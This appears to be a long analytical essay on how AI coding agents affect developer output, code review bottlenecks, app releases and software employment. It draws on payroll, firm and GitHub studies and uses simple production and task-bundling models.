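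The 0.25 is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues describe the calibration as suggestive and don't claim to have identified the true production function. They fit two numbers to five measured effects and assume that every layer has the same elasticity and weight. The formula also holds human effort fixed at each layer, but the focus mechanism implies that developers who spend less time coding will spend more on other work. Wordier code could also explain part of the sharp drop between lines and files, which helps lower the estimate. Demirer and colleagues reply that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion, but a developer may well accept a wordy one.

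The measured gains could be too high if developers adopt AI just as they start a busy project. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Commits settled about 23 per cent higher after developers adopted Docker. Even if that whole rise reflected busier developers, it would account for only a fraction of the 109 per cent rise for agents.

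The percentages also count developers equally, whether they make one commit a week or a hundred. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. Working alongside agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217 per cent more commits and the most active quarter 62 per cent more. The total amount of code therefore probably grew by less than the averages suggest.

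Releases are the weakest of the measures. A release can contain one small fix or a year's worth of features, so the count would understate the gain if developers now put more into each release. The estimates also leave out anyone with no releases in the weeks before adopting the tool, including people who shipped a first product because of AI. Only 2,800 of the study's 17,346 Claude Code adopters are included in the release estimates. Their releases rose by 29 per cent, but the rise was close to zero, with wide margins of error, for adopters of Codex and of GitHub's own agent in the code editor.

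All these outcomes come from public projects. Public traces identified only 24 per cent of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025, though those people did 73 per cent of their agent work in public projects. Developers who work only in private, many of them presumably at companies, may face slower or stricter review. The results also describe early adoption, since the last adopters in the sample started in December 2025. The gain in commits among Claude Code's first users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and the gap between commits and releases may have widened or narrowed since then.

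### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also examined public software releases. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although the growth began before agents were common. Monthly releases on Google Play fell from more than 120,000 in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

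Total use of new apps didn't increase. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling. More of the new software also went almost unnoticed. The share of App Store releases with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

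Demirer and colleagues conclude from this that the extra apps did little for users, even those with unusual needs whom a new app might have suited better. The rising share of unnoticed apps is weak evidence for this conclusion. The proportion of App Store releases with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, but the number of such apps still rose if total releases grew by more than half over the same period. The flat totals are better evidence, though they also would not show the benefit to someone who chose a good new app over a worse new one.

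Low use has two possible causes, which the researchers can't separate. The additional apps may be poor because their developers haven't tested and refined them, or people may have no attention left for new apps, so even a good one may go unnoticed. Better agents could improve the apps, but if attention is the limit, more and better apps will mostly compete for the same users.

### Completed work in 718 firms

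Data on public projects and app stores leave out most of the software that firms write for their own use. Chen and Stratton study this work using data from Jellyfish, a platform firms use to track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper draws on about 300 million events, including code changes, task records and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

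The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at early adopters with changes at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long each firm's legal approval, security checks and small trials took, and that this had little to do with the firm's growth. The comparison would be misleading if fast-growing firms also tended to approve new tools quickly.

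| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant rise | No significant rise; a rise above 12% ruled out |

These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because not everyone at an adopting firm uses the tools. Completed work means tasks and projects that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a work-tracking system. Teams resolve a task once the code is in use, so the measure is closer to finished software than a pull request is. The count would hide a gain if tasks had grown larger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no change in the average.

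Output may still have risen, even though no significant rise was found. With equal weights, the one-layer formula predicts that 30 per cent more code will raise output by 11 per cent if the elasticity is 0.25 and by 14 per cent if it is 1. An upper limit of 12 per cent is therefore consistent with the low elasticity from GitHub, but it only narrowly excludes an elasticity of 1.

Review is the most direct explanation for the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Discussing the paper's first version in January, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may also spend the time they save on extra tests or old technical debt, and that cautious firms may give AI their backlog of bugs instead of important new features. This work could be useful without raising the number of completed projects.

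Chen and Stratton found no detectable effect on employment. They can rule out that agents reduced a firm's total staff, measured from LinkedIn profiles, by more than 2.9 per cent. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so a firm with 100 engineers could still have lost 13 because of AI. A comparison between firms would also miss any change that affected adopters and non-adopters alike.

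The paper's 14 November version includes data up to August 2026. It covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Woodruff sees the new version as further evidence that agents produce code faster than developers can read it.

Code can also get stuck in automated building and testing. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis by CircleCI, which runs this process for thousands of teams. Overall activity rose by 59 per cent, but activity on the main branch fell by 7 per cent for the median team. Only 70.8 per cent of builds succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The 59 per cent figure doesn't appear to be a median, so a few very active teams could explain part of the gap.

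### When agents review as well

These bottlenecks may be specific to one generation of tools. If agents also take over review and testing, people will slow down less of the process. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow in this way.

In the one-layer example, the formula implies that doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. If the firm also increases its review capacity by 50 per cent, using either people or agents, output rises by 68 per cent. Without the extra code, the same increase in review capacity would raise output by only 16 per cent. Firms that produce more code therefore have a strong reason to invest in faster review.

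Many developers already use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers, of whom 82 per cent had used AI for review and 93 per cent had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes using Claude Code or Codex to identify which pull requests in an incoming batch need attention.

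So far this hasn't removed the bottleneck. In the survey Kerner reports, half the respondents said each developer now opened at least 25 per cent more pull requests than before AI, and 45 per cent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 per cent were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who hadn't. Developers with the longest review queues may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI makes the problem worse.

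*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company that had given its engineers a "2x mandate". The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers undid slightly fewer merged changes, which is some evidence that the company could drop many human reviews without letting in more serious faults. But teams usually undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, so the decrease in undone changes could also mean that less thorough reviewers noticed fewer problems.

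The company didn't get rid of its review queue either. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merge, and reviewers left about 9 per cent more comments on them. Substantive reviews never returned to their earlier speed.

In public projects, agents' pull requests get merged sooner than people's but often need more discussion. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the median time to merge was shorter for agents in every month studied. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. A short time to merge is weak evidence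 that review was easy, because a change that nobody reads can be merged immediately. But the share of projects that merged all their agent pull requests without review fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026.

Agents may also make changes easier or harder to read. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 77 per cent longer after a project started using agents. Reviewers get more explanation but also more text to check against the code.

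How much human review agents can replace depends partly on whether their comments are as useful as people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research in which AI-written comments led to changes less often than human ones. In its own analysis of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5 per cent named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. In one case, a reviewer pointed out a function that fitted the project's usual pattern better than the one the agent had documented. Such comments were more common in larger projects, and reviewers made them on people's pull requests too.

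An agent can search the code for such a function, so this part of review may be easier to automate than the part that depends on a team's unwritten knowledge. A model may also miss its own mistakes when it reviews a change it wrote.

Firms can also relieve the bottleneck by reorganising. Demirer, interviewed in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, attributes the findings to workflows that firms designed before AI. He suggests smaller teams, with more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software. The formula holds human effort at these later layers fixed, but this change would increase it, so releases could start to catch up with code even if the agents got no better.

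## Whether task exposure predicts hiring and employment

A team that reorganises around agents may end up with more developers, fewer, or different ones. An exposure score can't predict which, because it describes individual tasks, while firms hire people to do whole jobs. The effect on employment also depends on how hard it is to split a job's tasks, how much expertise the remaining tasks need, and how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper.

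These conditions vary by kind of developer. A junior developer mostly takes well-specified issues from a team's backlog. A senior developer designs systems, reviews other people's code and is responsible for what the team ships. A contract programmer builds agreed pieces of software for outside clients.

### Strong and weak bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as a bundle of two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of them, or do that task alone and leave the person with the other. If the tasks are easy to split, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over one task and the job narrows. In a strong bundle, the tasks are hard to split, and AI makes the worker better at the job without replacing anyone.

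Suppose a developer spends 20 hours a week finding out what users need and 20 hours writing code, and an agent could write all of the code. If explaining the requirements to the agent takes 2 hours, handing over the coding leaves the developer with 22 hours of work. If the coding keeps raising questions that only someone who has talked to the users can answer, the explanations might take 19 hours, and handing it over saves only 1 hour. A measure that counts the share of time AI could take over gives 50 per cent in both cases.

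In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes three traits that make a bundle of tasks strong. The first is unpredictable demand, as when a routine complaint about a bug turns out to involve a much harder problem. The second is that doing one task makes a person better at the next. The third is that nobody can easily tell who caused a bad result, so clients and regulators want a person to hold responsible.

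Accountants have a strong bundle of tasks, because they apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated a 94 per cent probability that computers would automate the occupation. The US government now counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors and projects 5 per cent growth by 2034. It projects a 6 per cent fall for bookkeeping clerks, whose bundle is weaker. But such examples are easy to pick in hindsight. Forecasting with this theory requires measuring how hard a job is to split before seeing whether the job survives.

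The contract programmer probably has the weakest bundle of the three developers, because a client who has written a specification has already separated the coding from the rest of the work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) adds that AI can regroup tasks without fully automating any of them, by making it easier to pass context from one worker to another. A freelancer who also works out what the client needs is better protected.

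The junior developer's bundle is fairly weak too, because a senior colleague has already chosen and described each issue. The senior developer's bundle is strong, but Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a strong bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. If directing an agent well takes a senior developer's knowledge of the system, the senior developer may use the agent to take over the coding, and the firm would no longer need a junior to do it.

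### Removing easy tasks or expert ones

Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that lost much of their routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation | Mostly lost | Real hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | \$13.07 to \$18.17 (up 39%) | 1.62 to 1.11 million (down 32%) |
| Inventory clerks | Harder tasks, such as computing prices | \$14.30 to \$12.43 (down 13%) | 0.54 to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

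In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that haven't been automated. Automating the easy tasks makes the remaining work harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. When the expert tasks are automated, more people qualify and pay falls. The two kinds of clerk would have similar exposure scores.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent and its employment tended to fall. As a separate effect, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

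Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, use programming to show that the same task can count as expert work in one job and not in another. Basic coding may be one of a senior developer's easier tasks but a junior's main expertise. If agents take it over, the model predicts higher pay for senior developers and fewer people qualified for the job. For contract programmers, it predicts more competition and lower rates, because the remaining work is mostly describing what is needed and checking the result. Many people outside software can apparently do this, since users from other occupations in Anthropic's study of Claude Code got verified results nearly as often as software workers did.

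The model gives opposite forecasts for junior developer employment depending on how the forecaster defines the occupation. If "junior developer" is an occupation of its own, its employment should rise and its pay should fall when it loses its expert task. If juniors and seniors belong to one occupation that has lost its easy tasks, fewer juniors will qualify, and those who do will earn more.

### Demand for cheaper software

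Whether higher productivity reduces employment depends on how many more units customers buy. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day but customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price brings in enough new customers, the firm needs more than ten workers.

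The same reasoning for software gives

$$L = a\,p^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $L$ is employment, $a$ is the labour needed per unit of software and $p$ is the price, each as a multiple of its earlier level. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose agents cut the labour per unit by a quarter, so that $a$ is 0.75. If wages are the only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price also falls by 25 per cent. If wages are 60 per cent of the price and other costs don't change, it falls by 15 per cent.

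| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if the price falls 25% | Change in jobs if the price falls 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13% | −19% |
| 1 | 0% | −12% |
| 1.5 | +15% | −4% |
| 2 | +33% | +4% |

Imas says employment rises if the elasticity is above 1. That is correct when the price falls by the same proportion as the labour per unit, but in the second case the elasticity has to be above about 1.8. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the price stays the same and employment falls by a quarter.

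Labour savings should be measured per unit of finished software. Because review and other bottlenecks have held back output, agents have probably cut the labour per finished project much less than the labour per line of code. This would help explain why Chen and Stratton detected no effect on employment at the firms they studied. The elasticity of demand for software is harder to judge. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which suggests that consumers won't use many more, but firms may have long lists of internal tools they couldn't previously afford.

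Extra demand wouldn't help all developers equally. More projects mean more design and review, which favours senior developers. Juniors benefit only if firms still give them some of the work. A contract programmer's clients may be very sensitive to price, since a small business that couldn't afford custom software at 20,000 dollars might buy it at 2,000. But that business can also use an agent itself instead of hiring a programmer, so sales of programming services could fall even as the amount of software grows.

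### Young workers on payrolls

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure under the 2023 rubric.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 per cent across the sample.

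Firms mainly hired fewer young people. Young workers also left their jobs less often than in 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A forecaster who looks for AI's effects in layoffs would therefore miss most of this change.

Employment growth also varied with how people used AI in an occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure the share of automated use in each occupation. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where that share was one standard deviation higher. Use that complements workers had no significant relationship with employment in that age group and a slightly positive relationship for workers over 40.

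Base pay changed little, which doesn't fit the expertise model well, because it predicts that pay and employment will move in opposite directions. Software may be an exception, since the pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a time. This would make sense if the job had lost its easy tasks, but another possible explanation is that firms mostly cut hiring of lower-paid engineers. The figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of developers' pay.

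### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the higher rates could have reduced hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a sample of firms observed since 2018, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative fall is 17.8 points after controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates.

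*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests the same explanation with a different measure of sensitivity to interest rates, based on how employment in 300 industries responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy before 2020. When it excludes the most sensitive fifth of occupations, both of its estimates of the exposure gap are still negative, though one is imprecise.

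A correction after the pandemic explains part of the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. It kept falling after interest rates had peaked.

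Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms changes the results little, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain the decline in other exposed work. But this check doesn't show that AI caused the decline among young developers. ChatGPT arrived at about the same time as higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and a US tax change that stopped firms from immediately deducting software development costs.

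Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the decline to 9 points. In the sample of firms observed since 2021, the same control leaves a decline of 6 points, which isn't statistically significant. These smaller figures are closer to AI's effect if something else, such as disrupted schooling, hurt young graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, the control removes part of AI's effect.

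The decline is also much smaller in a national survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points (indistinguishable from zero) in the American Community Survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference between the two sources mostly to education, health care and public administration, so it may matter less for software. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that later data from another national survey are compatible with a decline as large as the one in the payroll data.

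### Unemployment and new hires

Unemployment figures show little effect so far. Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 per cent with none. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The test could have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

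In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates hadn't jumped from earlier summers in June to August 2026, when many new graduates were searching for work. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

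These findings can be consistent with the payroll data, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop after failing to find one in software reduces the number of young developers without adding to unemployment. Anthropic therefore also measured how often 22-to-25-year-olds started new jobs. In the most exposed occupations, that rate averaged 14 per cent below its 2022 level, a barely statistically significant drop. There was no such drop for workers over 25.

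Observed exposure is also weakly related to official employment forecasts. For every ten points of additional coverage, an occupation's projected employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower in the US government's forecast. Ratings from the 2023 rubric show no such relationship. This only compares one forecast with another, but it gives some reason to prefer records of AI use to ratings of what AI could do.

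### Job postings at firms exposed to agents

Much of this evidence covers years when people mostly used chatbots. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents using records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. The paper tracks weekly growth in the use of models that call software tools, for example to run code. It classes a firm as more exposed if the firm's shares tend to do better, after allowing for the overall market, in weeks when this use grows quickly.

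They fixed each firm's exposure just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, then compared later job postings with those from July to September. Over the next six months, postings grew 4.7 per cent less at firms whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for industry and firm characteristics. Before the release, exposure was not significantly related to growth in postings.

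The effect depended on seniority. With a control for general exposure to AI, the estimate was −4.5 per cent for non-senior jobs and an insignificant −0.4 per cent for senior ones. For jobs requiring at least six years of experience, it was slightly positive but also insignificant. Without the control for general exposure, junior postings did no worse than a firm's other postings. The divide was therefore between senior staff and everyone else, whereas in the payroll data it was between the youngest workers and the rest.

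It is doubtful how much of this reflects agents doing people's work. Investors may favour a firm in those weeks for reasons unrelated to how it uses agents, and job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. The results cover all occupations, and the largest estimate in the researchers' broader analysis of monthly data was for health care, where programming is a small part of the work. More exposed firms did mention AI agents more often in later financial filings, which is some evidence that the measure captures actual use.

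Task-based scores predicted changes in a firm's postings less well than this market measure. Once Borri and colleagues controlled for firms' characteristics, the 2023 rubric, Webb's patent index and Anthropic's observed exposure had little predictive power. The rubric can separate groups of occupations in which young people's employment later diverged, but it is a poor guide to which firms will cut back on hiring.

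None of these headline results is for software jobs alone, and Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers is too imprecise to fill the gap.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that software is a good test of whether capable AI leads to mass layoffs, because adoption has been fast and there are few regulatory barriers. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering the result. AI shrinks the building stage, but they argue that better models alone won't overcome what keeps the other two from being automated.

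They also found other causes for layoffs that the press or executives attributed to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder attributed the cuts to AI, but its workforce had more than tripled during the pandemic. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether AI contributed. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

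These cases are better evidence against mass layoffs than against job losses in general. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI mainly affects employment through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record. Job losses also include cuts made because managers expect AI to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 per cent because of AI they had put to use.

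Garicano argues that better models might not be enough, because projects constantly raise questions that no contract or specification settles, such as whose feature to delay when two customers want different things. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and people accept the decision partly because that person can be sued or fired if it goes wrong. An agent might choose as well as a manager, but under current institutions it can't be held responsible in this way.

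Silicon Continent reports a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This could happen even if agents don't take over deciding and delivering. If ten developers spend half their time on execution and agents take over all of it, the firm needs only five people for the rest, unless it wants twice as much software. The five who stay would probably be senior.

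A reader's comment on Imas's essay suggests why past employment might be a poor guide to future employment. Imas argues that firms gain the most from automating the last task in a job, because only then can they save the whole salary. The commenter infers that workers with many complementary tasks could become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their jobs. If so, stable employment among senior developers today is consistent both with their keeping their jobs and with their losing them later.

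Bundles can also weaken. According to a Princeton summary of Garicano's work, the main threat to workers comes from coordination becoming easier, which would let AI take over more tasks and leave people with little of their former jobs. If an agent could learn a system's history as well as the senior developer knows it, explaining each task would take little effort, and the senior developer's bundle would start to resemble the contract programmer's. Someone would still need to take responsibility for the work, but one person can do that for many agents.

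## What changes when the automating system is a general model

If one person becomes responsible for the work of many agents, those agents may all run on the same model. But economists developed the task framework for machines that each did a narrow job. A cash machine that counts notes faster is no better at approving loans, so a bank could consider the two tasks separately. A general model attempts any task someone describes, and a new version can be better at most tasks at once.

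### One improvement reaches every task

In their model of chains, Demirer and colleagues describe a general model by a single number, its quality $\alpha$. An agent succeeds at a task of difficulty $d$ with probability $\alpha^d$, so a task of difficulty 10 behaves like ten decisions in a row, each of which the model gets right with probability $\alpha$.

| Difficulty | Success at quality 0.90 | At 0.95 | At 0.99 |
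|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |

The order of the tasks is the same in every column, but a forecaster can't work out the dates from the order alone. Agents reach a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of difficulty 5, 10 and 20 at qualities of 0.87, 0.93 and 0.97. If quality rises from 0.87 to 0.97 within a year, agents become fairly good at all three almost together, whereas a rise over ten years gives developers time to adjust between one task and the next.

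Firms may also adopt AI in a different order, delegating some harder tasks before easier ones. Delegating saves time once the success rate exceeds the ratio of checking time to manual time, $t_A/t_M$, so a task is worth delegating when quality passes $(t_A/t_M)^{1/d}$. A task of difficulty 10 that takes 15 per cent as long to check as to do by hand is worth delegating once quality passes 0.83. A task of difficulty 1 that takes 90 per cent as long to check is worth delegating only once quality passes 0.90, so the harder task goes to the agent first.

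A model with uneven ability can succeed more often at a harder task than at an easier one. Suppose a company has trained its model heavily on one kind of work, so that its quality is 0.95 there and 0.85 elsewhere. The model then succeeds 60 per cent of the time at a task of difficulty 10 within that kind of work, and 44 per cent of the time at a task of difficulty 5 outside it.

Evidence from a wide range of jobs partly supports a single quality. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge more than 60,000 answers by 41 models to text-based tasks from O\*NET. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. Frontier models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is roughly what a rise in $\alpha$ would produce at these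 success rates. But larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, a difference that a single number can't describe.

Task length had surprisingly little effect on success. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 60 per cent. In the formula, that corresponds to a 23 per cent increase in difficulty, approximately. If difficulty had risen in proportion to length, the success rate would have dropped below 1 per cent. In about half of the job families, length had no detectable effect. Average success also varied across job families, from 49.8 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

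Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress resembles a rising tide more than a series of crashing waves, so workers should see automation coming. This is less reassuring for software developers, because the workers in the study judged single written answers, not changes to a codebase, and METR's time horizons come from technical tasks on which success rates fall much more steeply as tasks get longer. When success falls that steeply, a modest improvement can take a model from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding.

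### Who does the new tasks

The framework relies on new tasks to offset displacement and assumes that people will do them first. History supports this. Autor (2026) reports in *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* that 60.3 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. The additions include "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

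The lecture slides also match the wording of patents to occupations. They count a patent as augmentation if it resembles what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembles the tasks its workers perform. Occupations with 10 per cent more augmentation patents gained about 2 per cent more new job titles. Automation patents made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for augmentation. But a list of job titles can't show how often machines did new work from the start, because that work never becomes anyone's job.

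Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that innovation creates truly new tasks. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, far smaller than the entries in O\*NET, and argue that innovation only recombines them. Their example is prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what output is wanted, writing instructions, reading and judging the result, and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI models existed. If a general model can already do each of the smaller tasks, it may be able to do a new combination of them before people have done it.

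Coding agents have created several such tasks, and so far people do much of the work. Johnston and colleagues report that each week more than 10 per cent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once, and that about 27 per cent use "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. People also usually make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions. Anthropic found that when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. Reviewing agents' code is less clearly a human task, since nearly half the organisations in Kerner's survey already rely on agents for it.

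Directing agents may not stay a human task for long either. In Autor's life cycle of tasks, machines take over work once someone has codified it, and a skill file codifies part of directing an agent. Once an experienced developer has written a skill file for preparing a release, a colleague can start the process with a one-sentence request, or a scheduled program can start it without anyone asking.

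In the wage equation, a group's wage depends heavily on who gets the new work. Suppose, as before, that automation takes a tenth of the group's tasks, output rises by 3 per cent and the elasticity between tasks is one half. Suppose also that enough new tasks appear to replace the whole loss. If the group gets all of them, its wage rises by about 6 per cent. If it gets half, its wage falls by 4 per cent, and if agents get all of them, it falls by 14 per cent.

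### Coding outside software jobs

A general model can also move a task from one occupation to another. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth among non-developers. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the fastest-growing groups outside software were managers, salespeople and lawyers. Anthropic attributes success in these sessions mainly to knowledge of the problem. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert in that session.

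Demirer and colleagues offer an explanation in the part of their model that lets firms redesign jobs. A worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and the firm pays that wage for every hour, including the hours that need little skill. Splitting the work between two people avoids this waste but adds a hand-off, in which one has to explain the work to the other. The cost of a job is

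$$\left(\sum c_b\right)\left(t^H + \sum t_b\right)$$

where $c_b$ and $t_b$ are the skill and time that each task in the job needs, and $t^H$ is the time it takes to hand the work on. If an agent does a step inside a chain, nobody needs the skill for that step, only the skill to check the final output.

Suppose an accountant needs 2 hours to specify a report, a developer needs 4 hours to program it, and the hand-off between them takes 2 hours. Each task requires one unit of skill, and a job's labor cost is its hours multiplied by the total skill it requires. Two separate jobs cost 8 units, including 2 for the hand-off, while one person with both skills would cost 12, so the firm employs a developer. Now suppose an agent writes the program, and checking the report takes 1 hour and 0.2 units of skill. The accountant takes over the work, because one person doing everything costs 3.6 units, compared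 with 4.2 if a second person does the checking. If the hand-off took only 1 hour, two jobs would remain slightly cheaper, at 3.2 units, which is why Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

In this example the developer loses the task even though a person still directs and checks the work. An exposure score can flag the developer's programming task, but it doesn't show that the accountant will take it over. Many scripts that accountants make don't displace a developer, because they would never have been worth a developer's time.

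### The same model as author and reviewer

When one agent writes a change and another reviews it, both may run on the same model. The framework treats writing and reviewing as separate tasks, so a firm can decide separately whether to automate each. That is reasonable if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's. But two copies of a model have the same training and may make the same wrong assumption about, say, time zones.

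Suppose a share $e$ of changes contain a defect, and the model can never see a share $s$ of those defects, however often it looks. Each review misses a share $m$ of the others. After $n$ reviews, the share of changes with an undetected defect is

$$e\left[s + (1-s)\,m^n\right]$$

With $e$ at 10 per cent and $m$ at 20 per cent, even a moderate blind spot makes repeated reviews almost useless.

| Reviews by the same model | Defects left if no errors are shared | Defects left if 30% are shared |
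|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 3.1% |

The best choice of reviewer then depends on who wrote the code. If the model misses 20 per cent of the defects in code written by people, it misses 44 per cent of those in its own. A person who misses 40 per cent of the defects in either kind of code would review people's code less well than the model does, but would review the model's code slightly better. A firm could also use a model from another company, though models trained on similar data may share some errors.

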